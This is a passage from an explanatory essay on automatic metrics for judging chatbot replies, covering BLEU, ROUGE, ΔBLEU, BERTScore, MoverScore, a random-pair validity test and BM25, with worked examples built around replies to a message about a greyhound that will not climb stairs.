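BLEU-2 had its highest correlation with human ratings on Twitter, at 0.36, far below the 0.95 correlation between two halves of the raters. It fell to 0.04 on Ubuntu, where every correlation in the table could easily have arisen by chance. The researchers suggest that correct answers to technical questions contain specific terms that the chatbots seldom produced.

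The BLEU-4 row is odd. Almost every reply had a BLEU-4 close to zero, and only four examples scored above one billionth, yet its Spearman correlation on Twitter is nearly as high as BLEU-2's. Smoothing explains this. Suppose a reply has no matching runs of three or four words, and smoothing gives both of those precisions a tiny value ε. If there is no brevity penalty, then

$$\text{BLEU-4} = (P_1 P_2\, \varepsilon^2)^{1/4} = \sqrt{\varepsilon \cdot \text{BLEU-2}}$$

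The order of the replies is the same as under BLEU-2, so the Spearman correlation hardly changes. The Pearson correlation depends on the scores themselves, and a few replies with real four-word matches score far higher than the rest, which is probably why it drops from 0.39 to 0.14. Liu and colleagues call BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 scaled, noisy versions of BLEU-2 and advise researchers who use BLEU on dialogue to count matches of at most two words. They add that BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 might work better on a larger test set, which might have more non-zero scores.

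BLEU-2's modest correlation with human ratings on Twitter fell when punctuation and very common words such as "the" were removed, from 0.36 to 0.20 (Spearman) and from 0.39 to 0.13 (Pearson). If BLEU-2 were measuring shared content, removing words with little content should have raised the correlations. BLEU-2 also gave higher scores to replies close in length to their references. The 47 closest in length had an average BLEU-2 of 0.074, against 0.042 for the 53 whose length differed by about six words or more. Human raters scored the two groups almost the same, at 2.66 and 2.57 out of 5.

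The embedding scores gave the most misleading result. On the full Ubuntu test set, the embedding average was 0.58 for one chatbot and 0.13 for another, with a margin of error of 0.003, which makes the first chatbot look far better. But the same score had a slightly negative correlation with human ratings on Ubuntu replies. The gap shows that the two sets of replies differed in their embeddings, but it is no evidence that people would prefer either set.

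One of their Twitter examples shows how this happens. Someone writes that they have never felt sadder and offers to tell the long story behind it. The recorded reply says the friend has all day to listen and ends with "youre welcome". The reply under test, "i know, i'm just so happy for you", scored highly on the embedding measures, but people rated it poorly. The researchers attribute the high score to the shared word "i" and the closeness of "happy" and "welcome" in the embeddings. They say such scores measure whether a reply is on the same topic as the reference.

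The sample was small, but BLEU and ROUGE have done no better in later tests on other data. Gupta and colleagues had people rate 500 replies to inputs from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. With one reference per input, the Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.03 for BLEU-4 and 0.07 for ROUGE-L.

More recent results are similar. *DRE* (2025) retested older scores on three dialogue datasets and found correlations with human ratings below 0.4 for BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, and above 0.6 for most scorers that use large language models. The paper proposes a scorer of that kind, so its comparison is not neutral, but its low figures for BLEU and ROUGE match those in other studies. In Zhang and Traum's test on 20 dialogues, ROUGE-L's correlation with their two human raters averaged −0.01 and 0.13.

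*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of scores for generated text, concludes that studies often find that these scores don't correlate with human judgement, or get inconsistent results. It adds that researchers check their scores on different tasks, with different statistics and with human ratings of uneven quality, which makes the published correlations hard to compare. ROUGE was built for summarisation, but the review cites a 2008 study in which it correlated poorly with human ratings of meeting summaries.

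### Scoring against more references

BLEU and ROUGE work better with more than one reference reply. When Gupta and colleagues added four references for each input, BLEU-4's Spearman correlation with human ratings rose from 0.03 to 0.22 and ROUGE-L's from 0.07 to 0.22. In one of their examples, a restaurant customer asks for the bill and the chatbot says "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you". All the human raters gave this reply full marks, but its BLEU-2 score against the recorded reply, which asks how everything was, is 0.03. Adding the new references, which include "i'll get it right away" and "i'll be right back with it", raises the score to 0.33.

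The extra references must be relevant to the message. Suppose an automatic search for more replies to the greyhound message found "I put new tyres on the car", from a conversation about something else. Standard BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if it occurs in any reference. All twelve words and all eleven bigrams of reply B would now match, and its BLEU-2 would rise from 0.69 to 1, the maximum.

Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015), in *ΔBLEU*, dealt with bad references by having people rate them. For each of 2,114 Twitter exchanges they used BM25 to find 15 similar exchanges among 29 million, and took the replies as extra references. They also added the original message itself, as if a chatbot had parroted it back. Five people rated each candidate as a reply to the original message, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to +1. They kept the bad candidates as examples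 of what a reply should not resemble. If $w_j$ is the rating of reference $g_j$, the new precision is

$$P_n = \frac{\sum_k \max_{j:\, k \in g_j} \big\{ w_j \cdot \min\big(h(k, r), h(k, g_j)\big) \big\}}{\sum_k \max_j \big\{ w_j \cdot h(k, r) \big\}}$$

with both sums running over all the replies in the test set. Each matching n-gram counts for as much as the best-rated reference that contains it, and an n-gram found only in bad references counts against the reply. If every rating is 1, the formula reduces to ordinary BLEU.

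Suppose people rate the carpet reference 0.9 and the tyre line −0.8. Nine of reply B's words occur in the carpet reference and add 0.9 each, while "new", "tyres" and "car" subtract 0.8 each. The unigram precision is $(8.1 - 2.4)/10.8 \approx 0.53$. By the same method, the bigram precision is $(6.3 - 3.2)/9.9 \approx 0.31$, and the combined score is 0.41. That is well below the perfect score from pooling, but still too high for a reply that makes no sense. Reply A's score does not rise, because neither reference mentions treats.

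Because the raters judged each reference against the conversation, their ratings make the score depend on the input, which it otherwise ignores. The input message is itself one of the references, so an echo like reply C raises or lowers a chatbot's score depending on how people rated that message as a reply.

Galley and colleagues then compared the scores of pairs of systems on blocks of 100 replies. With a single reference, BLEU's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.26. Adding only the well-rated references raised it to 0.34, while adding all of them raised it to 0.32. ΔBLEU reached 0.48 with all the references. These correlations would be lower for single replies. ΔBLEU also requires about 170,000 human ratings up front, five for each of 16 extra references on 2,114 exchanges. Developers can then score new chatbots without more ratings, but they have to repeat the work for another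 kind of conversation.

Tsuta, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2023), in *Uncertainty-aware Automatic Evaluation Method for Open-domain Dialogue Systems*, replaced the human raters with a neural network. They trained it on Japanese tweets with several replies, using two replies to the same tweet as a positive example and randomly paired exchanges as negative ones. The network then estimated whether a reply found elsewhere on Twitter would suit a given message.

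Tsuta and colleagues also changed the search, matching exchanges by the meaning of the original message alone, which let in more varied replies. Galley's method looks for exchanges that share words with both the message and its reply, and this can retrieve irrelevant replies. In one example, someone jokes that they drew a puma and lost ten followers overnight, and the recorded reply is "It's very funny". The word search retrieved "Synchronization rate is too high", because in Japanese the two replies end in the same expression.

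On 300 replies to 100 tweets, BLEU with a single reference had a Spearman correlation of 0.15 with the average human rating. ΔBLEU reached 0.36 with human-rated references, and a fully automatic version that uses a neural network's ratings instead reached 0.33. Individual raters agreed with one another at 0.63 to 0.77, about twice as well as either version of ΔBLEU agreed with them. Adding a trained scorer that compares the reply with the input raised the automatic version to 0.44. Replacing the human ratings requires a large stock of conversations in the right language. In this case, about 16 million exchanges were searched and the network was trained on 5.6 million.

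In *REAM#*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2021) examined how many references are enough. They collected 5,000 messages from Chinese social media, some with as many as 200 human replies, and had five people rate 14 chatbot replies to each message. To score a chatbot reply, they calculated its BLEU against each reference separately and kept the highest, rather than pooling the references. For each of 500 messages, they calculated the correlation between these scores and the human ratings across the 14 replies, then averaged the correlations.

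| References per message | Average Pearson correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 0.379 |
| 10 | 0.402 |
| 20 | 0.409 |
| 30 | 0.417 |
| 40 | 0.425 |

Going from three references to ten adds 0.06, and going from ten to forty adds only 0.02. Gupta and colleagues saw the same pattern on English conversations, with a steep rise up to three to five references and a plateau at about eight. BERTScore, which compares meanings, also gained slowly after ten references, so exact word matching is not the only thing limiting the scores.

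Pooling did worse. When Gao, Xu and colleagues added ten good references one by one, standard BLEU did not improve. They attributed this to BLEU being designed for whole test sets. Pooling may also have failed because, as in the greyhound example, it lets a reply collect matches from several references while resembling none of them. Scoring B against its best single reference would leave it at 0.69. Adding bad references, which were replies to other messages, to five good ones lowered the correlation under this method too.

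Even writing good references by hand is hard. In a small test on 30 messages, some annotators could see a model's estimate of how much each new reference would help. The annotators who worked without this estimate wrote references that gave unstable results, and their final sets were less useful than much smaller sets written with it.

The number of references needed also depends on the message. Gupta and colleagues point out that "Would you like to dance?" has fewer possible replies than "What did you do yesterday?", and suggest spending more of the budget on open-ended messages. The greyhound message is open-ended. To give reply D a fair score, someone would have to think of writing a reference about retired racing dogs and use some of the same words as the reply.

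### Where counting shared words works

Counting shared words works best when the task largely determines which words a good answer uses. Translation is the clearest case, and BLEU's high correlations with human judgments held across several languages. But those correlations come from average scores for whole systems (only five for Chinese, including two human translators), so they don't show how well BLEU works on single sentences. Papineni and colleagues also found that single-word matches tracked how much of the meaning a translation preserved, while longer matches tracked its fluency.

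Some chatbots have a task nearly as narrow. One program decides what to say, for example that a particular game is rated for teenagers, and a second puts it into words. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better there, though they had no data to check. Researchers still report it for such systems. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) reports BLEU alongside two scores that compare meanings and a check on whether the sentence contains the required facts. The extra checks are useful. For example, one generated sentence said that a game "is rated t (for physical)", where T should stand for Teen. It scored 0.92 on a measure that compares whole-sentence meanings and 0.61 on one trained on human ratings.

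Conversational search, where users ask for information and the system answers in sentences, falls somewhere in between. Liu, Zhou and Wilson (2021), in *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics*, found that word-overlap scores only weakly predicted which of two answers people preferred, though they generally did better than embedding-based scores. METEOR was the best overall. In one example, where the question was about a colour, BERTScore gave similar scores to a good answer and to poor ones that named other colours. Exact matching helps when the answer depends on one specific word.

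Overlap scores are more useful for comparing whole systems, but even this can fail when there is only one reference. Gupta and colleagues scored four chatbots and a set of human replies on the full DailyDialog test set. With one reference, the human replies had an average ROUGE-L of 0.168, lower than three of the four chatbots, the best of which scored 0.209. With several references, the human replies scored highest, at 0.350 against 0.304 for the best chatbot.

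Zhang and Traum found that a recent comparison between chatbots depended on faulty data. LAPDOG (2023) is a chatbot with an assigned personality that looks up short stories to give itself more to talk about. Its developers used BLEU, ROUGE and F1 in training, and reported higher scores on all three than for the same chatbot without the stories. Zhang and Traum reproduced this advantage with the original code, but noticed that the code dropped some turns of each conversation and assigned others to the wrong speaker. In one case it kept the answer "A little bit" but deleted the question about country music before it.

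They retrained both versions on the complete conversations. The chatbot without stories now had higher BLEU (8.03 vs. 6.56) and ROUGE-L (19.75 vs. 19.27), while LAPDOG still had a slightly higher F1. Human raters slightly preferred the version without stories, but the difference was not significant on 20 dialogues. BLEU and ROUGE could not have revealed the damaged conversations, because neither formula includes the input.

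## What BERTScore and MoverScore repair, and what they leave

BLEU and ROUGE miss good paraphrases because they match only identical words. BERTScore and MoverScore, both from 2019, compare word meanings instead. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference. A metric that treats "foreign" and "imported" as similar can rank the two correctly. But neither new metric uses the input, so they measure agreement with the reference better but still don't measure the reply's relevance to the input.

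### Word vectors that depend on the sentence

The embedding scores that Liu and colleagues tested on Twitter and Ubuntu used one fixed list of numbers per word, so "steps" had the same numbers in "carpet on the steps" as in "the next steps in the talks". A contextual embedding is instead a list of numbers for a word in a particular sentence. A neural network such as BERT, which learned from large amounts of text by guessing hidden words, produces it by reading the whole sentence, so the surrounding words affect each word's numbers. BERT also splits unfamiliar words into pieces, but whole words are enough to follow the method.

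Each list of numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. If $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ both have length 1, their cosine similarity is the dot product $\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}$.

### BERTScore step by step

BERTScore starts with a table of the cosine similarity between every word of the reference and every word of the reply. It then uses greedy matching, like one of the older embedding scores, so each word takes its best match in the other text whatever the other words have matched with. Recall is the average best match of the reference's words, and precision is the average best match of the reply's words. With $\mathbf{g}_i$ for the vectors of the reference and $\mathbf{r}_j$ for those of the reply,

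$$R = \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_i \max_j \mathbf{g}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_j \max_i \mathbf{g}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a chatbot recommends "rugs on stairs" where the reference has "carpet on the steps". The similarities below are made up for illustration.

| | rugs | on | stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **carpet** | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| **on** | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
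| **the** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| **steps** | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Recall is 0.80, the mean of the highest values in the four rows (0.80, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.90). Precision is about 0.87, the mean of the highest values in the three columns (0.80, 0.90 and 0.90), and F1 is 0.83. The only exact match is "on", so ROUGE-L gives the pair an F1 of $2/7 \approx 0.29$, and unsmoothed BLEU-2 gives it 0.

BERTScore can also weight words by inverse document frequency (IDF), which is high for words found in few texts. If "carpet" and "steps" counted three times as much as "on" and "the", recall in the example would rise from 0.80 to 0.83. Zhang and colleagues found that IDF weighting clearly helped with image captions but made little consistent difference in translation.

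### MoverScore and the cost of moving

MoverScore treats the comparison as a transport problem. Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, spread a total weight of 1 over the words of each text, usually giving rare words more. They then look for the cheapest way to move the weight from one text's words onto the other's, where the cost of moving a unit of weight is the distance between the two embeddings. If $C_{ij}$ is the distance between word *i* of one text and word *j* of the other, and $F_{ij}$ is the weight that travels between them, the total cost is

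$$\min_{F \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} F_{ij}, \quad \text{where } \sum_j F_{ij} = f_i \text{ and } \sum_i F_{ij} = f'_j$$

The two conditions require every word to send or receive exactly its own weight, $f_i$ or $f'_j$. A low cost means the texts are similar, and a common version of the score is 1 minus the cost.

In the stair example, give each of the four reference words a weight of 1/4 and each of the three reply words 1/3. For simple arithmetic, take the distance to be 1 minus the similarity. "Carpet" sends all its weight to "rugs", "on" to "on" and "steps" to "stairs". Each reply word still has room for 1/12, so "the" has to split its weight evenly among the three. The cost is

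$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) + \tfrac{1}{12}(0.50 + 0.40 + 0.45) \approx 0.21$$

and the score is 0.79. Under BERTScore's greedy matching, "the" simply took its best partner, "on".

Zhao and colleagues use the term soft alignment for splitting a word's weight over several partners or letting several words share one partner. Greedy matching also lets several words choose the same partner, but without limit, so the reply "carpet carpet carpet" would have a very high BERTScore precision, though a low recall. MoverScore limits the credit for such repetition, as clipping does in BLEU. The reference's single "carpet" can receive only a quarter of the reply's weight, and the rest must go to words that match poorly.

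The choice of matching method has made little difference. Zhao and colleagues gave BERTScore and MoverScore the same embeddings and scored translations into English from four languages with each. The two metrics' correlations with human ratings differed by at most 0.005. The embeddings mattered far more. Across seven languages, MoverScore's average correlation was 0.47 with fixed word embeddings and 0.73 with BERT's.

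BERTScore is also clearly better than BLEU at scoring individual sentences. Its rank correlation with human ratings of German-to-English translations was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for BLEU. Zhang and colleagues also tested the metrics on pairs of questions in which swapping words had often changed the meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". BERTScore's F1 ranked real paraphrases above false ones 69% of the time, while BLEU did so 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

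Results for chatbots are weaker, even on narrow tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested the scores on sentences that programs wrote to convey given facts about restaurants and hotels, with several references for each. No score reached even a moderate correlation with human ratings. MoverScore's best was 0.30, on ratings of how much of the required information a sentence conveyed, where BLEU-1 reached 0.23. The researchers suspect that the embeddings represent names and numbers poorly.

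### The greyhound replies under the new scores

A reply such as "Mine did that too before the stairs had rugs" would now score well, as it should. Replies A ("Try luring the greyhound up the stairs with treats") and D ("Poor thing, retired racers often never learned how") gain much less. In A, "stairs" matches "steps", but nothing in the reference is close to "luring" or "treats". D has no close counterpart for "retired" or "racers". Both replies mean something different from the reference, so a better measure of meaning correctly gives them low scores. A reader who takes the score as a measure of relevance will wrongly judge them less relevant.

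Reply B, the one about tyres, keeps its advantage. Most of its words come from the reference in the same order, so their contextual embeddings should be close too. *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors* (2021) gives reason to expect this. It used regression to separate the effects of grammar, meaning, word forms and shared words on such scores, and found the scores particularly sensitive to shared words.

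More references help only a little. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, had people write five further replies to each of about 19,000 inputs from DailyDialog. Even with several references, scores that count words or compare embeddings were poor at separating relevant replies from replies to other inputs, so comparing meanings does not solve the problem that one input can have many relevant replies.

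### Errors in the similarities themselves

BERTScore is also hard to interpret as a measure of agreement, because its scores bunch together near the top of a range that in principle runs from −1 to 1. *What Comes Next?* (2026) reports an extreme case from a test of AI systems that continue stories. The average BERTScores of 32 system configurations ran from 8.02 to 9.08 on a ten-point scale, while the ratings of three language models acting as judges ran from 3.30 to 9.39. Both measures ranked the configurations fairly similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.70, so much of the trouble is in interpreting the scores. A score of 0.85 looks like strong agreement but may be close to the lowest value that the formula ever produces. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) found that BERTScore was higher than people's ratings of simplified legal sentences in 82% of cases.

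Zhang and colleagues provide a correction. They paired a million sentences with other sentences at random, averaged the scores to get a baseline *b*, and rescaled each score *s* as

$$\hat{s} = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

With a baseline of 0.82, a raw score of 0.86 becomes 0.22. Rescaling makes the score easier to read, but it does not change the order of replies and cannot improve the correlation with human ratings.

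Common words also raise the similarity. *TrueReason* (2025), which describes a system that writes questions for learners, found that words like "what" and "why" raised the BERTScore of questions on different topics, so the developers removed common words before scoring. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that BERTScore was sensitive to this removal in English and Chinese. MoverScore was more sensitive to IDF weighting, which helped in English but was less dependable in other languages.

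Opposites are another source of error, because embeddings reflect the contexts in which words occur, and words such as "happiness" and "anger" occur in similar contexts. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) reports a BERTScore of 0.85 for a translation that differs from its reference only by swapping one of these words for the other. Negation causes similar errors. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews earlier tests in which BERTScore stayed relatively high when a sentence was negated but fell when it was changed in other ways. So the reply from Zhang and Traum's chatbot, "No, I love going to Disney World every year", would probably get a high BERTScore as well as a high BLEU.

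The result also depends on which network supplies the embeddings, and on which of its layers. A network like BERT processes a sentence in layers, each with its own set of vectors. Zhang and colleagues picked each network's best layer using translation data, so it may not be the best for other tasks. *FFCI* (2020), a framework for judging summaries, repeats the layer search for that task. In tests on answers to questions, *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021) found that the first two layers of an off-the-shelf network agreed best with human judgement, but that the last layer was far better once the network had been trained for the task.

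Even the choice between precision, recall and F1 can change how well BERTScore agrees with human judgements. On captions from 12 image-captioning systems, the correlation was −0.11 for precision, 0.89 for recall and 0.32 for F1. Readers cannot compare a paper's BERTScore with other published scores unless the paper states these settings.

### Putting the input in the reference's place

Neither formula requires the second text to be a reference. A developer could compare the reply with the input instead, without needing a recorded human reply. Zhao and colleagues hoped to move from references to source texts.

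This would improve the scoring of the greyhound replies in one respect, since reply A shares the greyhound and the stairs with the message and should now beat B, which shares neither. But C, the echo, shares eleven of its twelve words with the message and would score far higher than the others. D would still score low, because connecting "retired racers" with the message takes some knowledge of greyhounds.

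A good reply is rarely similar in meaning to the message it answers. The answer "$200 a month" is closely connected to a question about the rent, but it isn't a paraphrase of the question. See, Roller and colleagues (2019) showed this difference in *What makes a good conversation?* by making a chatbot favour words whose embeddings were close to that of the other speaker's last message. In their example, the message is "Do you go get coffee often", and the similarities are cosines between whole-sentence embeddings built from fixed word embeddings.

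| Strength of the push | Similarity to the message | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.02 | I do, when I am not playing the piano. |
| 5 | 0.40 | I do, usually at starbucks. |
| 8 | 0.59 | Not usually, especially when you drink latte. |
| 11 | 0.72 | Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc. |

The mild push helps, since the reply about Starbucks is more on topic than the one about the piano. With stronger pushes, the similarity keeps rising while the replies stop making sense. The reply with no push has a similarity of about zero, even though it answers the question well.

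People can also write irrelevant replies that should be hard to detect with a similarity score. Sai and colleagues asked annotators to write such replies for about 11,000 of their inputs, reusing words from the conversation or closely related words. In one conversation, a speaker boasts of doing 30 push-ups a minute, and one of the irrelevant replies is "Push up the window and look out for a minute".

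Researchers who have scored replies against the input have usually added a safeguard or a warning. *Augmenting Neural Response Generation with Context-Aware Topical Attention* (2018) compared each reply with the two previous turns and included a penalty based on a hand-made list of 60 dull replies. *Modeling What-to-ask and How-to-ask for Answer-unaware Conversational Question Generation* (2023) used BERTScore to compare generated conversations with the passage they were about, but warned that a very high similarity did not mean a very good conversation.

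Similarity to the source makes more sense when the task is to write a question about a passage, because the question has to concern something in it. *QRelScore* (2022) scores such questions by matching each word to the passage. It weights words by the network's attention, a measure of which words the network links, rather than by IDF, on the grounds that a rare word can occur in both texts without making them similar in meaning.

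### The random-pair test

A random-pair test can show whether a metric responds to content at all. Researchers score texts that belong together, then match the same texts at random, score them again, and check whether the true pairs score higher. The average score for random pairs is the baseline for interpreting any real score.

*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, June 2026) reports a large test of this kind. The researchers started with 15,000 questions posted in September 2025 on r/AskReddit, a Reddit forum for open-ended questions. Five small open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters (from the Mistral, Qwen, Granite, Falcon and Llama families) answered each question in under 50 words. The researchers dropped every question that any model declined to answer, which left 11,528.

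The references were the direct replies to each post, with a median of 14 per question. The researchers scored every answer against every reply, then took either the best match or the average. For the random pairs, they shuffled each model's answers so that every post received an answer to a different question. Both sets therefore contain the same answers, with the same lengths and style.

The table shows the lowest and highest mean scores among the five models. "Cosine" is the cosine similarity between two whole-text embeddings from MPNet, a network trained to give related sentences similar embeddings.

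| Score | Best match, true pairs | Best match, random pairs | Average, true pairs | Average, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.21 to 0.23 | 0.16 to 0.18 | 0.061 to 0.076 | 0.042 to 0.059 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.023 to 0.038 | 0.012 to 0.021 | 0.006 to 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.006 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.22 to 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.065 to 0.087 | 0.033 to 0.059 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.056 to 0.066 | 0.029 to 0.046 |
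| BERTScore F1, raw | 0.85 to 0.87 | 0.84 to 0.85 | 0.82 to 0.83 | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| BERTScore F1, rescaled | 0.20 to 0.27 | 0.12 to 0.18 | 0.034 to 0.078 | −0.015 to 0.026 |
| MoverScore | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.012 to 0.018 | −0.021 to −0.008 | −0.071 to −0.065 |
| Cosine | 0.56 to 0.59 | 0.17 to 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.040 to 0.056 |

On average, every metric scores true question-answer pairs higher than random ones. But more than half of the ROUGE-1 score remains when the answer belongs to another question. For raw BERTScore the gap is only one to three percentage points, so a reported F1 of 0.85 is only slightly higher than what unrelated answers get. Rescaling makes the gap easier to see but doesn't remove the problem, since Qwen's answers had a rescaled F1 of 0.18 when matched with the wrong questions, and Granite's had 0.20 when matched with the right ones.

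Krishnappa and colleagues measured the gaps with Cohen's *d*, the difference in means divided by the typical spread, where 0.8 counts as large. The gap between true and random pairs, which they call validity, was about 2 for cosine and 0.8 for BERTScore precision. If the scores follow bell curves, a gap of 0.8 means the wrong answer outscores the right one on between a fifth and a third of posts. This helps explain why these scores separate true pairs from random ones on average, while Sai and colleagues found such scores poor at sorting individual replies.

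They also measured discriminative power, the largest gap between any two of the five models, and found that no score did well on both this and telling true pairs from random ones. Cosine was best at telling the pairs apart but gave all five models nearly the same score, with gaps below 0.1. BERTScore precision was much worse at telling the pairs apart but seemed to separate the models well, with a gap of up to 0.63.

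Most of BERTScore's apparent advantage came from the length of the answers. Its precision ranked the models almost exactly from the shortest answers (Qwen, 12 words on average) to the longest (Llama, 33). A short Reddit reply can cover nearly all the words in a short answer. Removing the effect of length with a regression reduced the largest gap from 0.63 to 0.09 for precision and from 0.53 to 0.11 for F1. MoverScore's largest gap barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.34, so it picks up some difference between the models besides length.

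The researchers suggest that the trade-off comes from training the networks to represent related sentences close together and unrelated ones far apart. This makes random pairs easy to spot, but it also squeezes all on-topic answers into one small region. They did not test this explanation directly. The five models may also be about equally good, in which case a score that fails to separate them is correct. Three language-model judges hardly separated them either, except on relevance, where longer answers got higher ratings. There were no human ratings to settle the question.

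The same judges also rated how directly each answer addressed the question, seeing only the question and the answer for this rating. On a sample of 1,000 posts, the true answers averaged 4.07 to 4.59 out of 5 and the mismatched ones about 1.2. Here the judges compared the reply with the input, whereas the scores in the table compare it with other people's replies.

Random pairs are also an easy test, because an answer to a different question is usually on a different topic. A reply that stays on topic without responding, like the greyhound echo, would probably pass. The study provides little evidence about such replies, because it prompted the models not to restate the question.

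## How BM25 scores a reply against its input

Like the language-model judges in Krishnappa and colleagues' test, BM25 compares a reply with its input, but it uses no neural network or recorded human reply. It adds up a score for each word the two texts share, giving rare words more weight than common ones, and adjusts for repetition and the length of the reply.

### A formula for ranking documents

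"BM" stands for "best match", and 25 is the formula's number in a series that researchers at City University in London tried in a search system called Okapi. Robertson, Walker and colleagues (1994), in *Okapi at TREC-3*, made BM25 by combining two earlier formulas, BM11 and BM15. They were preparing for TREC, a series of conferences for which research groups test their search systems on the same documents and queries. The new formula seemed slightly better, "at the cost of another parameter to be guessed". The documents averaged about 2,600 characters, far longer than most chat replies.

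The theory behind it is about probability. A search engine cannot know whether a user will find a document relevant, so it estimates how likely that is from the words in the document and puts the likeliest documents first. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, set out the derivation step by step. They turn the probability into odds, which leaves the order of the documents unchanged. They then assume that, among relevant documents and among irrelevant ones, each word occurs independently of the others, so the odds become a product with one factor per word. Next they drop every word that is not in the query. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over the query's words:

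$$\sum_{w \in \text{query}} \log \frac{P(\text{count of } w \mid \text{relevant})}{P(\text{count of } w \mid \text{not relevant})}$$

Dropping the other words matters for reply D, the one about retired racers. Its informative words are not in the greyhound message, so the formula counts them as no evidence either way. Robertson and Zaragoza defend this as a neutral starting point for a search engine that has no information linking those words to the query.

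To score a chatbot's reply, a developer puts the input in the query's place and the reply in the document's place.

### The formula part by part

As in the BLEU formula, $h(w, r)$ counts the word $w$ in the reply $r$, and $|r|$ is the reply's length. Let $\bar{\ell}$ be the average length of the replies in some collection. The score of the reply for the input $c$ is

$$\text{BM25}(c, r) = \sum_{w \in c} \text{IDF}(w) \cdot \frac{h(w, r)\,(k_1 + 1)}{h(w, r) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|r|}{\bar{\ell}}\right)}$$

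*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) uses the same version of BM25 to look up handbook passages for a language model taking the exam.

**IDF** is the weight of a word. If the collection has $N$ replies and $n$ of them contain the word, then

$$\text{IDF}(w) = \ln\left(1 + \frac{N - n + 0.5}{n + 0.5}\right)$$

An older version of the IDF leaves out the 1 and can turn negative. It comes from the derivation above, for the usual case in which nobody has marked any documents as relevant. Robertson and Zaragoza then assume that half of the relevant documents contain each query word, and they estimate the word's frequency in irrelevant documents from the whole collection. A word found in more than half of all documents therefore counts as a sign of irrelevance. If 6,000 of 10,000 replies contain "the", its older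 IDF is −0.41. Reply B ("Mine was the same until I put new tyres on the car") would then score −0.51, below "I don't know", because it contains "the". Lucene, the search library behind much commercial search software, adds the 1 to prevent this, as Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues (2020) explain in *Which BM25 Do You Mean?*.

**Saturation** limits how much repeating a word can add to the score. In a reply of average length, with $k_1 = 1.2$, the fraction is 1 for a word that occurs once, 1.375 for two occurrences and 1.96 for ten, and it never reaches $k_1 + 1 = 2.2$. The reasoning is that a document either is or is not about the thing a word names. Each repetition makes it a little more certain that the document is about greyhounds, but repetition adds nothing once that is certain. The factor $(k_1 + 1)$ in the numerator is optional and does not affect the ranking. According to *Integrating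 the Probabilistic Models BM25/BM25F into Lucene* (2009), it is there so that a single occurrence in a text of average length gives a fraction of exactly 1, and the word contributes just its IDF.

**Length normalisation**, which $b$ controls, reduces the credit for matches in long replies. Robertson and Zaragoza give two reasons why one document may be longer than another. Its author may be wordy, in which case the counts should shrink in proportion to the length ($b = 1$). Or it may cover more material, in which case they should not shrink ($b = 0$). Setting $b = 0.75$ is a compromise. With this value and an average reply length of nine words, a single match earns 1.38 times its IDF in a three-word reply and 0.71 times its IDF in an eighteen-word reply.

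### Working out the scores

Suppose the collection has 10,000 replies averaging nine words, and let $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0.75$. The counts below are invented. The remaining word of the greyhound message, "my", occurs in none of the five replies, so its weight does not affect their scores.

| Word in the input | Replies containing it | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| greyhound | 10 | 6.86 |
| adopted, refuses | 20 each | 6.19 each |
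| climb | 30 | 5.79 |
| stairs | 50 | 5.29 |
| sister | 100 | 4.60 |
| and, it | 4,000 each | 0.92 each |
| a, to | 5,000 each | 0.69 each |
| the | 6,000 | 0.51 |

Reply A, "Try luring the greyhound up the stairs with treats", has nine words, which is exactly the average, so the length part of the formula equals 1. "Greyhound" and "stairs" occur once each and contribute their full IDF. "The" occurs twice and contributes 1.375 times its IDF:

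$$6.86 + 5.29 + \frac{2 \times 2.2}{2 + 1.2} \times 0.51 = 6.86 + 5.29 + 0.70 = 12.85$$

Reply B has twelve words, and the only one it shares with the message is "the", which it uses twice. The length part is $0.25 + 0.75 \times 12/9 = 1.25$, and multiplying it by $k_1$ gives 1.5:

$$\frac{2 \times 2.2}{2 + 1.5} \times 0.51 = 1.257 \times 0.51 = 0.64$$

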